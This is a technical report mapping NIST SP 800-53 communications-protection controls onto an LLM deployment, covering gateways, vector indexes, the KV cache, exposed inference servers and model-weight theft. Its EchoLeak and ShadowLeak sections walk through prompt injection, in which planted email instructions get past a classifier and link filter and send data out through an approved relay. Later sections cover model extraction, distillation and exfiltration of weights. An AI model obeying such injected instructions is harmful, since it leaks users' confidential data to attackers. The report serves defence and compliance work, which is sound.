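# Protecting LLM traffic, model weights and vector indexes under the NIST SP 800-53 SC controls

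## The SC controls and the data in an LLM deployment

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has maintained it since 2005 and issued the current fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, in September 2020. The catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter prefix. The System and Communications Protection (SC) family covers network boundaries, the protection of data in transit and in storage, cryptographic keys, and the separation of programs that share a machine.

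NIST wrote the SC family for information systems in general, which in practice meant databases, mail servers, laptops and the like. A large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one fragment at a time, handles kinds of data for which the family has no special wording. These are the prompt (the text sent to the model, with any attached documents), the completion (the text the model generates in reply), the numbers that make up the model itself, and the numbers that a search system derives from documents. Under SP 800-53, the organization running the system is mostly responsible for deciding what each control requires for each kind of data.

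### From catalogue to obligation

A control is a numbered requirement, such as SC-7, Boundary Protection. An enhancement is a numbered addition that strengthens a control. For example, SC-7(10) adds a requirement to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized movement of information out of a system.

Many controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. SC-13, on cryptography, consists almost entirely of them. *System and Communications Protection*, a page from FedRAMP, the government's authorization program for cloud services, gives the current text. The control requires the organization to determine its "cryptographic uses" (the first blank) and implement the required types of cryptography for each use (the second blank). Sometimes a law or a higher authority sets the values. Otherwise the organization chooses them, and many agencies do this once for all their systems.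 For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2025) combines the NIST controls with the department's own parameter values. Once chosen, a value becomes a permanent part of the control and is recorded in the system's security plan.

How many controls a system needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard from 2004, the agency rates three kinds of loss separately: loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. The rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A second standard, FIPS 200, then takes the worst of the three as the level of the whole system:

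impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) explains this "high water mark" by noting that the three security objectives depend on one another, so a compromise of one usually ends up affecting the others.

SP 800-53B contains the baselines, which are the sets of controls that NIST selects for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The SC family has 47 active controls, numbered up to SC-51 because NIST has withdrawn four. The low baseline includes 10 of them, the moderate baseline 18 and the high baseline 20. Most enhancements, including SC-7(10), are not in any baseline.

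A baseline is a starting point that the agency tailors. It can drop a control that doesn't apply, substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection, or add controls from the rest of the catalogue. If it drops a control, the plan has to record the reason and the responsible officials have to approve it. For LLMs the additions probably matter more than the removals. NIST built the baselines without assuming that insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time) exist in the organization. An agency that faces these threats will likely need more controls than its baseline contains, and anyone guarding a valuable model should assume that both are present.

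The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Circular A-130 require federal agencies to implement a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls, including on systems that contractors or other organizations operate on their behalf. Cloud providers that sell to agencies meet the controls through FedRAMP. Contractors that keep controlled unclassified information (sensitive, but not secret) on their own systems follow SP 800-171 instead, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from the moderate baseline and that agencies impose by contract. Separate instructions cover national security systems. Everyone else may use SP 800-53 voluntarily.

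### An example deployment

Suppose a federal benefits agency runs an LLM assistant for its caseworkers. A leak of claimants' records would do serious harm, so the system has a moderate impact level.

The model is open-weight, which means that its developer published the weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored as files, and together with the code that runs them, they are the model. This one has 70 billion, at two bytes each:

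70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB

The original model is free, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. But the agency has fine-tuned its copy, training it further on past case decisions. The resulting file is not public and may contain traces of the records used to train it.

The inference server consists of the software and accelerators that load the weights and turn prompts into completions. In this deployment, it is one machine with eight GPUs. If the software splits the weights evenly, each GPU holds 17.5 GB.

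The assistant also needs to look things up. The agency has cut its policy manuals and case notes into one million passages of about 2 KB each. A second, much smaller model has converted every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. A vector index is the database that stores these lists and finds the ones nearest to a query. With 1,024 four-byte numbers per passage, it holds

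10⁶ × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

of embeddings, plus roughly 2 GB of the passages themselves. (An embedding in this index is twice the size of the text it stands for.)

A proxy called the model gateway sits between the application and the models, where it authenticates, filters, logs and routes requests. All these components are inside one authorization boundary, which encloses everything whose operating risk a single official accepts.

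### One request, step by step

A caseworker asks whether a claimant's new part-time job changes her housing benefit, and types in the claimant's name.

1. The question travels from the browser to the application server under TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. The application server decrypts it there (engineers call this point TLS termination), holds it in memory as readable text, and saves it to a conversation history on disk.
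2. The application sends the question through the gateway to the embedding model, which runs on the inference server, and receives 1,024 numbers back. The question has now crossed the network again, and so has its embedding.
3. The application sends that embedding to the vector index. The index compares it with the million embeddings it holds in memory and returns the text of the five nearest passages. Copies of the embeddings and passages also sit on the index's disk and in its backups.
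4. The application joins its standing instructions, the five passages and the question into one prompt of about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), or 12 KB of text, and sends this to the gateway. The gateway decrypts the prompt, checks the application's credentials, applies its filters, writes the prompt to a log and forwards it over a second encrypted connection.
5. The inference server receives the prompt in main memory and copies it to the GPUs. The weights took a longer version of this route when the server started: from the agency's model store across the network to local disk, then through main memory to the GPUs, where they stay.
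6. The GPUs process the prompt, passing partial results to one another over links inside the machine. They keep some of their intermediate results in a KV cache, so that the model need not recompute the whole prompt for every token it generates.
7. The completion goes back token by token through the gateway, which logs it, and the application, which adds it to the history, to the caseworker's screen.

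The KV cache deserves a closer look because it has no real counterpart in an ordinary office system. For each token, each layer of the model stores one set of numbers called keys and another called values. A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight keys and eight values per token, and each of those is a list of 128 two-byte numbers:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

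The cache for 3,000 tokens, about 12 KB of text that includes a claimant's name, holds just under 1 GB of derived data on the GPUs. Inference servers often keep the cache after the answer is complete in case another prompt begins with the same text, and some move older entries to main memory or to disk.

### The eight controls that bear on this data

Eight of the 18 SC controls in the moderate baseline provide most of the protection for the data in an LLM deployment. In the table, a "managed interface" is a point, such as a gateway or firewall, where the organization controls traffic across a boundary.

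| Control | What the organization must do | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| SC-4, Information in Shared System Resources | Prevent unauthorized or unintended transfer of information through resources that users or programs share | Moderate, high |
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's edge and at key points inside; connect to outside systems only through managed interfaces | Low, moderate, high |
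| SC-8, Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity | Protect the confidentiality of transmitted information, its integrity, or both | Moderate, high |
| SC-12, Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management | Create and manage keys according to requirements that the organization sets | Low, moderate, high |
| SC-13, Cryptographic Protection | Decide where to use cryptography, and implement the chosen type for each use | Low, moderate, high |
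| SC-23, Session Authenticity | Protect the authenticity of communications sessions | Moderate, high |
| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | Protect the confidentiality or integrity, or both, of the stored information that the organization names | Moderate, high |
| SC-39, Process Isolation | Keep each running process in its own execution domain | Low, moderate, high |

These selections date from 2020 and are still current. Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, which NIST (2025) issued that August mainly to improve the security of software updates, did not change the baselines. Within the SC family, it changed only the list of related controls under SC-1, the control on policy and procedures.

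The low baseline omits SC-8 and SC-28, so if an agency rates its chatbot low-impact, no SC control in its baseline specifically requires it to protect prompts on the network or conversation histories on disk. SC-13 does apply, but the agency chooses which cryptographic uses it covers. Other rules cover part of the gap. AU-9, an audit control in all three baselines, requires the agency to protect audit logs from unauthorized access, and a 2015 OMB memorandum requires HTTPS on public federal websites. The moderate baseline adds SC-8 and SC-28 with the enhancements SC-8(1) and SC-28(1), both titled Cryptographic Protection. Without SC-8(1), an agency could satisfy SC-8 by physical means, such as running the cable through a locked room.

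SC-28 has a blank in which the benefits agency names the information to protect at rest. If its plan names "case records", an assessor might pass the system with the case database encrypted but the vector index, the gateway's log and any KV cache on disk unencrypted, although each of these holds material from case records. The control allows the agency to list all of them, but the agency has to think to do so.

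The argument that a KV cache is too short-lived for some controls to apply looks weak, though the agency would have some basis for making it. NIST's baselines assume that information in the system is "relatively persistent", with a useful life of days or weeks, and NIST allows that some controls may not apply where an assumption fails. A cache entry may last only minutes. But the baselines also assume that several people use the system and that some of its information is not for sharing among them, which fits the caseworkers' inference server. The claimant's record, from which the server computed the cache, also persists for years.

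Removing SC-4 is easier to justify. NIST classes it as supporting confidentiality only, so an agency whose system is rated moderate purely because of integrity or availability may be able to remove it after a risk assessment. That might suit an assistant that answers questions from published leaflets, but the benefits agency has to keep the control.

### Guidance written for AI systems

Agencies that work through these questions separately will reach different answers. The usual remedy is an overlay, a published adjustment of a baseline for one kind of system or use. An overlay can add or remove controls, set values that a control leaves to the organization, and explain how a control applies to a particular technology. NIST has long had an overlay for industrial control systems.

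MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, made an early attempt at something similar for AI. Its SAFE-AI framework, from the first half of 2025, maps the attacks in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to the relevant SP 800-53 controls. An assessor can use it to find which controls matter against a given attack, but it is not NIST guidance and is not binding.

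NIST began its own project that summer and on August 14, 2025 published a concept paper for a series of overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The proposed use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes briefly, were generative AI, predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify, such as résumé screeners), single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST said it chose SP 800-53 because an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the infrastructure beneath it, and because many organizations already use these controls. It also said that using the overlays is voluntary.

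The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) circulated for a January workshop. It covers predictive AI and gives two worked examples, forecasting equipment failures and screening job candidates, neither of which involves prompts or completions. NIST assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, though it says it will revisit that assumption, and the outline concentrates on what AI adds.

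Within the SC family, the outline tailors two enhancements, SC-7(10) on exfiltration and SC-5(3) on detecting denial-of-service attacks. Neither is in the moderate baseline. Under the new text for SC-5(3), organizations would watch for uncontrolled queries and for a model that overloads its own system through endless retraining. A further list of candidates includes SC-5, SC-23, SC-28, SC-32 (System Partitioning), SC-39 and SC-43 (Usage Restrictions).

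SC-8, SC-12 and SC-13 are not on the list, so the January text identifies nothing specific to AI about encrypting traffic, managing keys or choosing cryptography. All three are already in the moderate baseline, but so are SC-5, SC-23, SC-28 and SC-39, which are on the list, so that is probably not why NIST left them out. The omission may mean very little, since NIST calls the list "not complete" and asked readers to point out gaps.

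The volume that would matter for the benefits agency is IR 8605B, *Adapting and Using Generative AI*, the third of five planned reports. The schedule has slipped. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft of one use case early in fiscal year 2026 (autumn 2025). The January outline moved the introductory and predictive volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026). The other drafts were to follow through 2026 and 2027, with final versions of all volumes in 2027 if resources allow. In early December 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed no public draft of any volume.

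On November 9, NIST published a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on AI agents, and is taking comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The draft is not an overlay, but it is relevant to the overlays because NIST builds them by matching controls to the attacks in the previous edition. NIST may have to redo some of that work for the new edition.

The page's title reflects a change of vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of September 29 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the legal definition stays the same and that existing rules and contracts are exempt. NIST renamed the project COSIS on October 20 but didn't change its earlier documents. Anyone looking for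 the generative volume will need to search under both names, especially since some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

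## Boundary protection for prompts, completions and tool calls

Clause (a) of SC-7, Boundary Protection, requires an organization to monitor and control communications at the system's external managed interfaces and at key internal ones. Clause (b) requires publicly accessible components to sit in subnetworks that are physically or logically separated from internal networks. Clause (c) permits connections to outside networks and systems only through managed interfaces, made up of boundary protection devices arranged according to the organization's security and privacy architecture. NIST's examples of managed interfaces include gateways, routers, firewalls and encrypted tunnels, so a model gateway counts as one.

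NIST does not specify which internal interfaces are "key". For the benefits agency, the gateway is an obvious choice because every prompt and completion passes through it. The connection between the application and the vector index is easier to overlook, but it carries text from case notes with every question.

### Three things called a boundary

The authorization boundary is an administrative line, so two machines in the same rack can be on opposite sides of it. OMB Circular A-130 excludes separately authorized systems from the boundary, even if components inside it connect to them.

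The network perimeter, where the agency's network meets networks it doesn't control, often encloses many systems. NIST allows an organization to run boundary protection as a common control, which many systems inherit, and the protected boundary is then wider than any one system's authorization boundary. The caseworkers' assistant might inherit its internet firewall from the department this way. But traffic between the application and the vector index doesn't pass through that firewall, so the agency still has to meet the internal half of clause (a) itself.

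Engineers also speak of a trust boundary, the limit of what they trust a component with. They might trust the inference server with every claimant's name but not with internet access. A trust boundary can also run through a prompt. The assistant's standing instructions come from the agency, but one of the five retrieved passages could be a letter from a claimant's landlord that was filed with the case notes. Both reach the model in the same 12 KB of text over the same permitted connection, so a firewall cannot separate them.

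### The enhancements that do most of the work

NIST's baselines require the enhancements that limit outgoing traffic only at the moderate level and above. A low-impact chatbot could arguably meet SC-7 with a firewall that lets its servers call any internet address, as long as someone monitors the traffic.

SC-7(3), Access Points, requires the organization to limit the number of external connections, because fewer connections are easier to monitor. NIST does not specify a maximum. If ten applications each hold their own key to an outside model provider, the organization has ten connections to monitor. Routing their traffic through one gateway reduces this to one.

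Under SC-7(5), Deny by Default, an organization blocks all inbound and outbound network traffic except connections it has approved as essential. The U.S. Department of Education makes an exception where all traffic is encrypted and authenticated under a zero trust architecture, which verifies the identity behind every request regardless of where on the network it comes from. That exception looks risky for LLM agents, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has valid credentials and sends encrypted requests.

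SC-7(8) requires the organization to route specified internal traffic to specified external networks through authenticated proxy servers. NIST notes that these proxies can log connections and block specific web addresses, IP addresses and domain names. A model gateway can serve as this proxy if the model is outside the system. In the benefits agency's deployment, the model is inside the system, so the gateway is an internal managed interface under clause (a), and the agency needs another proxy for traffic that leaves the system.

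SC-7(21) requires the organization to isolate the components it names, for example with firewalls, separate subnetworks or virtualization. It is only in the high baseline, so the benefits agency would have to add it. The component most worth isolating is the one that holds the weights. SC-7(18), Fail Secure, is also only in the high baseline, but any agency with a gateway should consider it. Some gateways can switch to a backup provider when a model stops responding. If the backup is a commercial API, an outage could send claimants' records outside the system without anyone having approved it.

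Because the assistant handles personal records, the privacy baseline adds SC-7(24). This enhancement requires the agency to set rules for processing personal information and to monitor compliance at external interfaces and key internal boundaries.

### Where the model runs

In the example deployment, the model weights are on the agency's own server. A prompt enters the system when the caseworker's browser connects to the application server, and from there it crosses only internal interfaces. CA-9, Internal System Connections, requires the agency to authorize and document each internal connection. CA-3, Information Exchange, covers exchanges with other systems, so it doesn't apply when the application server sends the prompt to the model. FedRAMP applies only if the agency rents the machines from a cloud provider.

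Suppose instead that the agency uses a model that a cloud provider hosts inside its authorized government cloud. Even if the prompt travels over a private link rather than the internet, it leaves the agency's authorization boundary and enters the provider's, so CA-3 applies. The agency must approve the exchange and document the interface, the security requirements and each side's responsibilities, usually in an agreement. SA-9, External System Services, requires the agency to hold the provider to the agency's security requirements and monitor compliance. The agency's authorizing official remains responsible for the risk. The provider's FedRAMP authorization saves the agency from assessing the provider's controls from scratch, but only for services within its scope, which may not yet include a newly launched model service.

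FedRAMP's current guidance on SC-7, which concerns clause (b), lets a provider use any technical means of logical separation, provided that traffic can't pass from publicly accessible components to internal networks without inspection and authorization. For a model service, this means a checkpoint between the public API endpoint and the inference servers. The guidance doesn't require inspection of a prompt's content, so a device that checks only credentials and protocol would probably satisfy it.

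FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) also offered providers a test to use in place of the traditional boundary. The scope includes everything likely to handle federal information or affect its security. In a model service, that should include the prompt logs, the caches and any classifier that screens prompts for abuse. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), part of a set of rules launched on June 24, requires providers to document how and why they use third-party resources that could affect federal customer data, and what they do to reduce the potential impact. An agency can check this documentation to find out whether its prompts go to the model's developer.

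The remaining arrangement is a commercial API with no federal authorization. The prompt crosses the agency's external interface and travels over the internet to the provider. CA-3 and SA-9 still apply, but the authorizing official has to judge the provider without a FedRAMP assessment. Federal policy generally expects cloud services that handle agency data to have one, so it is hard to see how the benefits agency could justify this arrangement for claimants' records.

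The security company Dragos planted unique links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November 2026 and watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had been stealing prompts from inside three inference providers for months without the providers' knowledge. Some of the stolen prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that nobody stores them. In the largest breach, the attacker had requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker copied requests as they arrived. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, removed the three from its platform and withdrew 125 endpoints from its Zero Data Retention list.

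Other prompts reached unintended recipients without a break-in. A different router had forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace where sellers logged what they received. Prompts sent to US hosts of one Chinese lab's models triggered the same link-fetching software as prompts sent to the lab directly. Under CA-3(7), the CA-3 enhancement for onward transfers, the organization identifies downstream systems and stops the exchange if it can't verify their controls. The enhancement isn't in any baseline, and the router's customers could not have carried it out because the router had told no one about the forwarding.

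### A rule set for the benefits agency

To make SC-7(5) concrete, the agency lists which components may open connections to which others. The table also includes components that the deployment needs in practice: a separate store for the gateway's logs, a job that updates the vector index, a proxy for tool calls, and an import host (a machine used only to bring in new models). The sample tool looks up a claimant's wages in another agency's database.

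| Component that opens the connection | Destination | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' browsers | Application server | HTTPS from logged-in users |
| Application server | Model gateway | Questions to embed, and prompts |
| Application server | Vector index | Searches, no changes |
| Model gateway | Inference server | Requests to the two approved models |
| Model gateway | Log store | New entries, no reading or deletion |
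| Indexing job | Model gateway | Passages to embed |
| Indexing job | Vector index | New and updated entries |
| Inference server | Model store | Reading approved weights at start-up |
| Application server | Tool proxy | Calls to approved tools |
| Tool proxy | Wage database | Lookups at one fixed address |
| Import host | Public model repository, through an outbound proxy | Downloads of a named model during an approved import |
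| Import host | Model store | Files that have passed the agency's checks |
| Anything else | Anywhere | Deny and log |

A real rule set would also cover administrators, backups, software updates and the login service. Each row controls which system can start a connection, and replies return over the same connection. So the inference server can reply to the gateway but can't start a connection to it. It can start connections only to the model store.

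That restriction doesn't limit the assistant, because a model doesn't open network connections. To use a tool, it generates text with the tool's name and arguments, and the application reads this text and makes the call. An agent is a program that repeats this cycle, feeding each result back to the model. The rules for tools therefore belong on the application and the tool proxy. In this design, the proxy fixes the address of the wage database and the model fills in only the claimant's details. A general tool for fetching web pages would undo much of the rule set, because the model would choose the destination, and anyone whose writing ends up in the prompt might choose it too. The CA-3 approval for the wage database should also list the fields that the tool sends.

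Model downloads need their own row because some inference software fetches a model from a public repository if it can't find the files locally. If the inference server has no route to the internet, a mistyped model name produces an error instead of an unreviewed download. The Department of Education's standard, in its overlay on incoming traffic, advises against allow rules that contain "ANY" or "ALL" and calls for logging on the rule that denies everything else. Both practices make sense for outgoing traffic too, although a broad rule is tempting because repositories often deliver large files from additional domains. The outbound proxy should also permit only downloads, since many repositories accept uploads at the same addresses.

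Domain-name lookups are an easy way to leak data and easy to miss. If a server is allowed to look up any name on the internet, an attacker who controls it can put data into the names, and the lookups will carry that data to a name server the attacker chooses. The agency can prevent this by giving the inference server a resolver that handles only internal names.

The gateway also needs protection, because every prompt passes through it and it holds credentials for the models behind it. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) described attacks on decoy servers that imitated LiteLLM (a widely used gateway) and servers that connect models to tools. The attackers tried to steal credentials, run commands and mine cryptocurrency.

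### Servers with no boundary at all

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. It found about 30 subdomains and checked them for open ports other than the standard web ones. Within minutes it found two that led to a database anyone could query from a browser. According to Fortune (2025), the database required no password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company.

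DeepSeek did not have to follow SP 800-53, but by its terms this was a clear SC-7 failure, because an internal log store was reachable from the internet with no managed interface in front of it. Encrypting the disk would not have helped. That protects against someone who steals the drive or copies the raw files, but a running database decrypts its data for every query it accepts, and this one accepted every query. A password would have stopped Wiz, as would a firewall rule like the one in the table that lets only the gateway reach the log store.

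Many inference servers are open in the same way. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default. Changing one setting opens it to the network, and its local interface requires no login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models showed signs of access by strangers. Visitors to such a server can use, copy and add models.

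SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reported a much larger number, 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. But that total includes every host seen at any point in 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. SentinelLABS also found that 48% advertised tool calling, which it considers the most serious risk. That figure may overstate the danger, because a model can support tool calls without being connected to any tools.

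Counts of "AI infrastructure" are even larger and cover more than inference servers. Censys found 267,915 internet addresses with exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up from 164,088 the previous October (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). More than two-fifths of the July total ran n8n, a workflow automation tool. Sabin (2026) cautions in *Companies are building with AI* that the data doesn't establish how many of the systems an attacker could exploit. A VPN company's September scan found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a web login in front of them (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

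Attackers find these servers quickly. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) described 14 decoys that his company put online in late October. The first malicious request came within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests were only for model lists and version numbers. Sysdig, another security company, described an attacker who connected a hacking tool to an open Ollama server and used the server's computing power for free, without exploiting a software flaw. A developer at the benefits agency could easily make the same change to Ollama's settings on a test machine, but deny-by-default rules at the perimeter would still keep the server unreachable from outside.

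### Data that leaves through an allowed destination

EchoLeak is a harder case because the system had boundary controls and the data passed through them anyway. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from public sources.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's device automatically tries to load the image, which would send the address, and the details in it, to the attacker.

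Microsoft had defenses at each stage. A classifier looked for malicious instructions, but the email's wording got past it. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, which should have stopped the attack, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The attacker sent the data out through that service.

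Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and it became public on June 11. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral list SC-7 among the controls relevant to the outside link, the image and the Teams service, and add SC-7(3) for the Teams service. Whether SC-7 was met depends on how strictly one reads it. The browser connected only to approved destinations, so an assessor comparing its traffic with the list of approved domains would have found nothing wrong. But clause (a) requires an organization to control communications, and Microsoft had not controlled where the Teams service would send them. When an allowlist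 includes a relay, it effectively includes every address that the relay will contact. The stricter reading seems better, and under it the list was far too broad, though few assessors would test for this. SC-7(10), on exfiltration, was clearly not met, but no baseline requires it.

AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement, comes closer to the problem because it concerns where information may go and not just which machines may connect. It is already in the moderate baseline. The policy it enforces is a blank, however, and an agency that fills this in with its firewall rules gains nothing. A more useful policy would take account of what went into the prompt. Nobody can reliably tell which passage influenced which word of a completion, so the cautious approach is to treat the completion as being as sensitive as the most sensitive input and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one:

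sensitivity(completion) = max(sensitivity of each input)

trust(completion) = min(trust of each input)

The agency could then forbid any automatic outbound request based on a completion that is both sensitive and untrusted. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak regardless of how the attacker worded the email, but it would be a nuisance in some systems. Case files are full of letters from outsiders, so nearly every answer about a claimant would be both sensitive and untrusted, and a caseworker would have to approve each wage lookup. Applying the rule to image loading would cause almost no inconvenience, since the assistant doesn't need to display images.

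SI-15, Information Output Filtering, requires the organization to check that a program's output matches the expected content. It isn't in any baseline, so the agency would have to add it. For this assistant, the expected content is formatted text with links to the policy manual, and the filter should rebuild each answer using only those elements. Microsoft's filter looked for a forbidden pattern, so a link written a different way got through.

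Reddy and Gujral rate output filters as ineffective against automatic image loading, and rate restrictions on where the browser can connect more highly. These ratings are theoretical because they ran no experiments. The low rating for filters also seems inconsistent with their advice that the filter should drop disallowed images. A filter that removed all images would have blocked automatic image loading, while restricting the browser would have worked only if no approved site could act as a relay.

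An agency that hosts its own assistant can put all of this in place, but one that uses a provider-hosted assistant may not even see the data leave. In ShadowLeak, a related attack that researchers reported in June 2025, ChatGPT's research agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request might never appear in the customer's own monitoring. With a provider-hosted assistant, the agency's main options are to require flow control and output filtering from the provider under SA-9, or to leave the assistant's connections to email and the web switched off.

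## Stopping model weights from leaving

SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, requires the organization to "prevent the exfiltration of information" under clause (a) and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses under clause (b). That frequency is the only parameter the organization sets. Unlike SC-28, the enhancement doesn't let the organization specify which information to protect, so on its face it covers both a single claimant's name and a 140 GB model file.

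NIST says the enhancement applies to accidental leaks as well as deliberate theft. It suggests techniques such as disconnecting unneeded external interfaces, enforcing strict protocol formats and watching for unusual volumes or types of traffic. The moderate baseline doesn't include SC-7(10), so the benefits agency would have to add it. An assessor can't verify that nothing will ever leave a system and will probably judge clause (a) by the techniques in place, so the tests in clause (b) are more informative.

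### Copying a model and imitating it

In its January 2026 outline, NIST broadens the enhancement for AI. Boundary protections should keep a deployed model's algorithms, data structures and training data from escaping "as a function of application usage", so exfiltration includes anything an outsider can learn by sending the application ordinary requests. The tests would look for places where an attacker can enter data that draws out training data. NIST warns that an attacker who already knows part of a record can extract more of it. The benefits agency could test for this by entering the first half of a case record from the fine-tuning data and checking whether the assistant supplies the rest.

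NIST wrote this text for predictive AI, and the generative volume may differ. It would certainly need to revisit NIST's suggestion that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be enough to prevent it. That seems reasonable for a résumé screener, but for a company developing the most capable models, an unreleased model may be its most valuable asset.

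Someone who copies the weight files has the model itself and can run it anywhere, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. An attacker who can only query the model gets a less complete copy. They can work out some of its parameters from its responses (model extraction) or train a different model on those responses (distillation). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reviews earlier work on both. Researchers have used queries to recover all the weights of a simple classifier and the exact final layer of a much larger model. Distilled models typically perform well below the original.

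SC-7 is much better at stopping someone from copying the weights than at preventing extraction or distillation. Copying the weights requires a very large transfer, usually to an unapproved destination, and a firewall can block it. Extraction and distillation use valid requests and answers, which the managed interface is meant to let through. A gateway can limit how many queries each user sends and flag accounts with unusual volumes. These measures slow an imitator down, but a patient one with several accounts can still collect the answers available to any customer.

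Leaks of training data through answers are also hard to stop at the boundary, but the agency can reduce them when it fine-tunes the model. SI-19(6), which NIST lists as a candidate for the overlay, calls for differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. Answers from a model fine-tuned this way reveal less about any one claimant.

### Where the idea of a bandwidth limit came from

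Model weights are much larger than secrets such as passwords. A frontier model can fill terabytes, so a defender can slow theft by limiting outbound bandwidth. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB of data, however they broke in. They credit the idea to a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Anthropic's work in 2025.

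The RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, also introduced the security levels that AI developers now refer to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five levels of protection. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 adds protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 against the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 against those agencies' top-priority operations.

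*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Nevo, the report's lead author, recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those that employees use. Most people would reach the model only through a vetted API with a limit on throughput. Anyone who needs freer access to the weights would work on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks. The essay's list of attacks also includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". A throughput limit on the main server would not protect such copies, for example a forgotten backup.

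Anthropic put a version of this into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 rules. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights and can block unusual bandwidth use. The company expected the limits to become low enough that an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get a model out before someone noticed. It also reported an immediate benefit, because setting limits forced its engineers to find out what data was leaving and why.

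Anthropic's longer report on the same measures calls the control experimental and describes it as a step towards air-gapped networks, should these become necessary. It puts sophisticated insiders, nation-state attackers and comparably skilled groups outside the standard's scope, and NIST's baselines exclude much the same attackers.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as the cloud providers that host them, and that Anthropic therefore probably couldn't keep its promise to withstand corporate spies at those providers. Anthropic's report does require third-party partners to implement equivalent controls, including logical separation and protection against insiders. But a limit on the developer's own connection can't stop someone who reads the weights from the provider's side, so the developer needs SA-9 (External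 System Services) as well as SC-7 (Boundary Protection).

### The SL5 Standard

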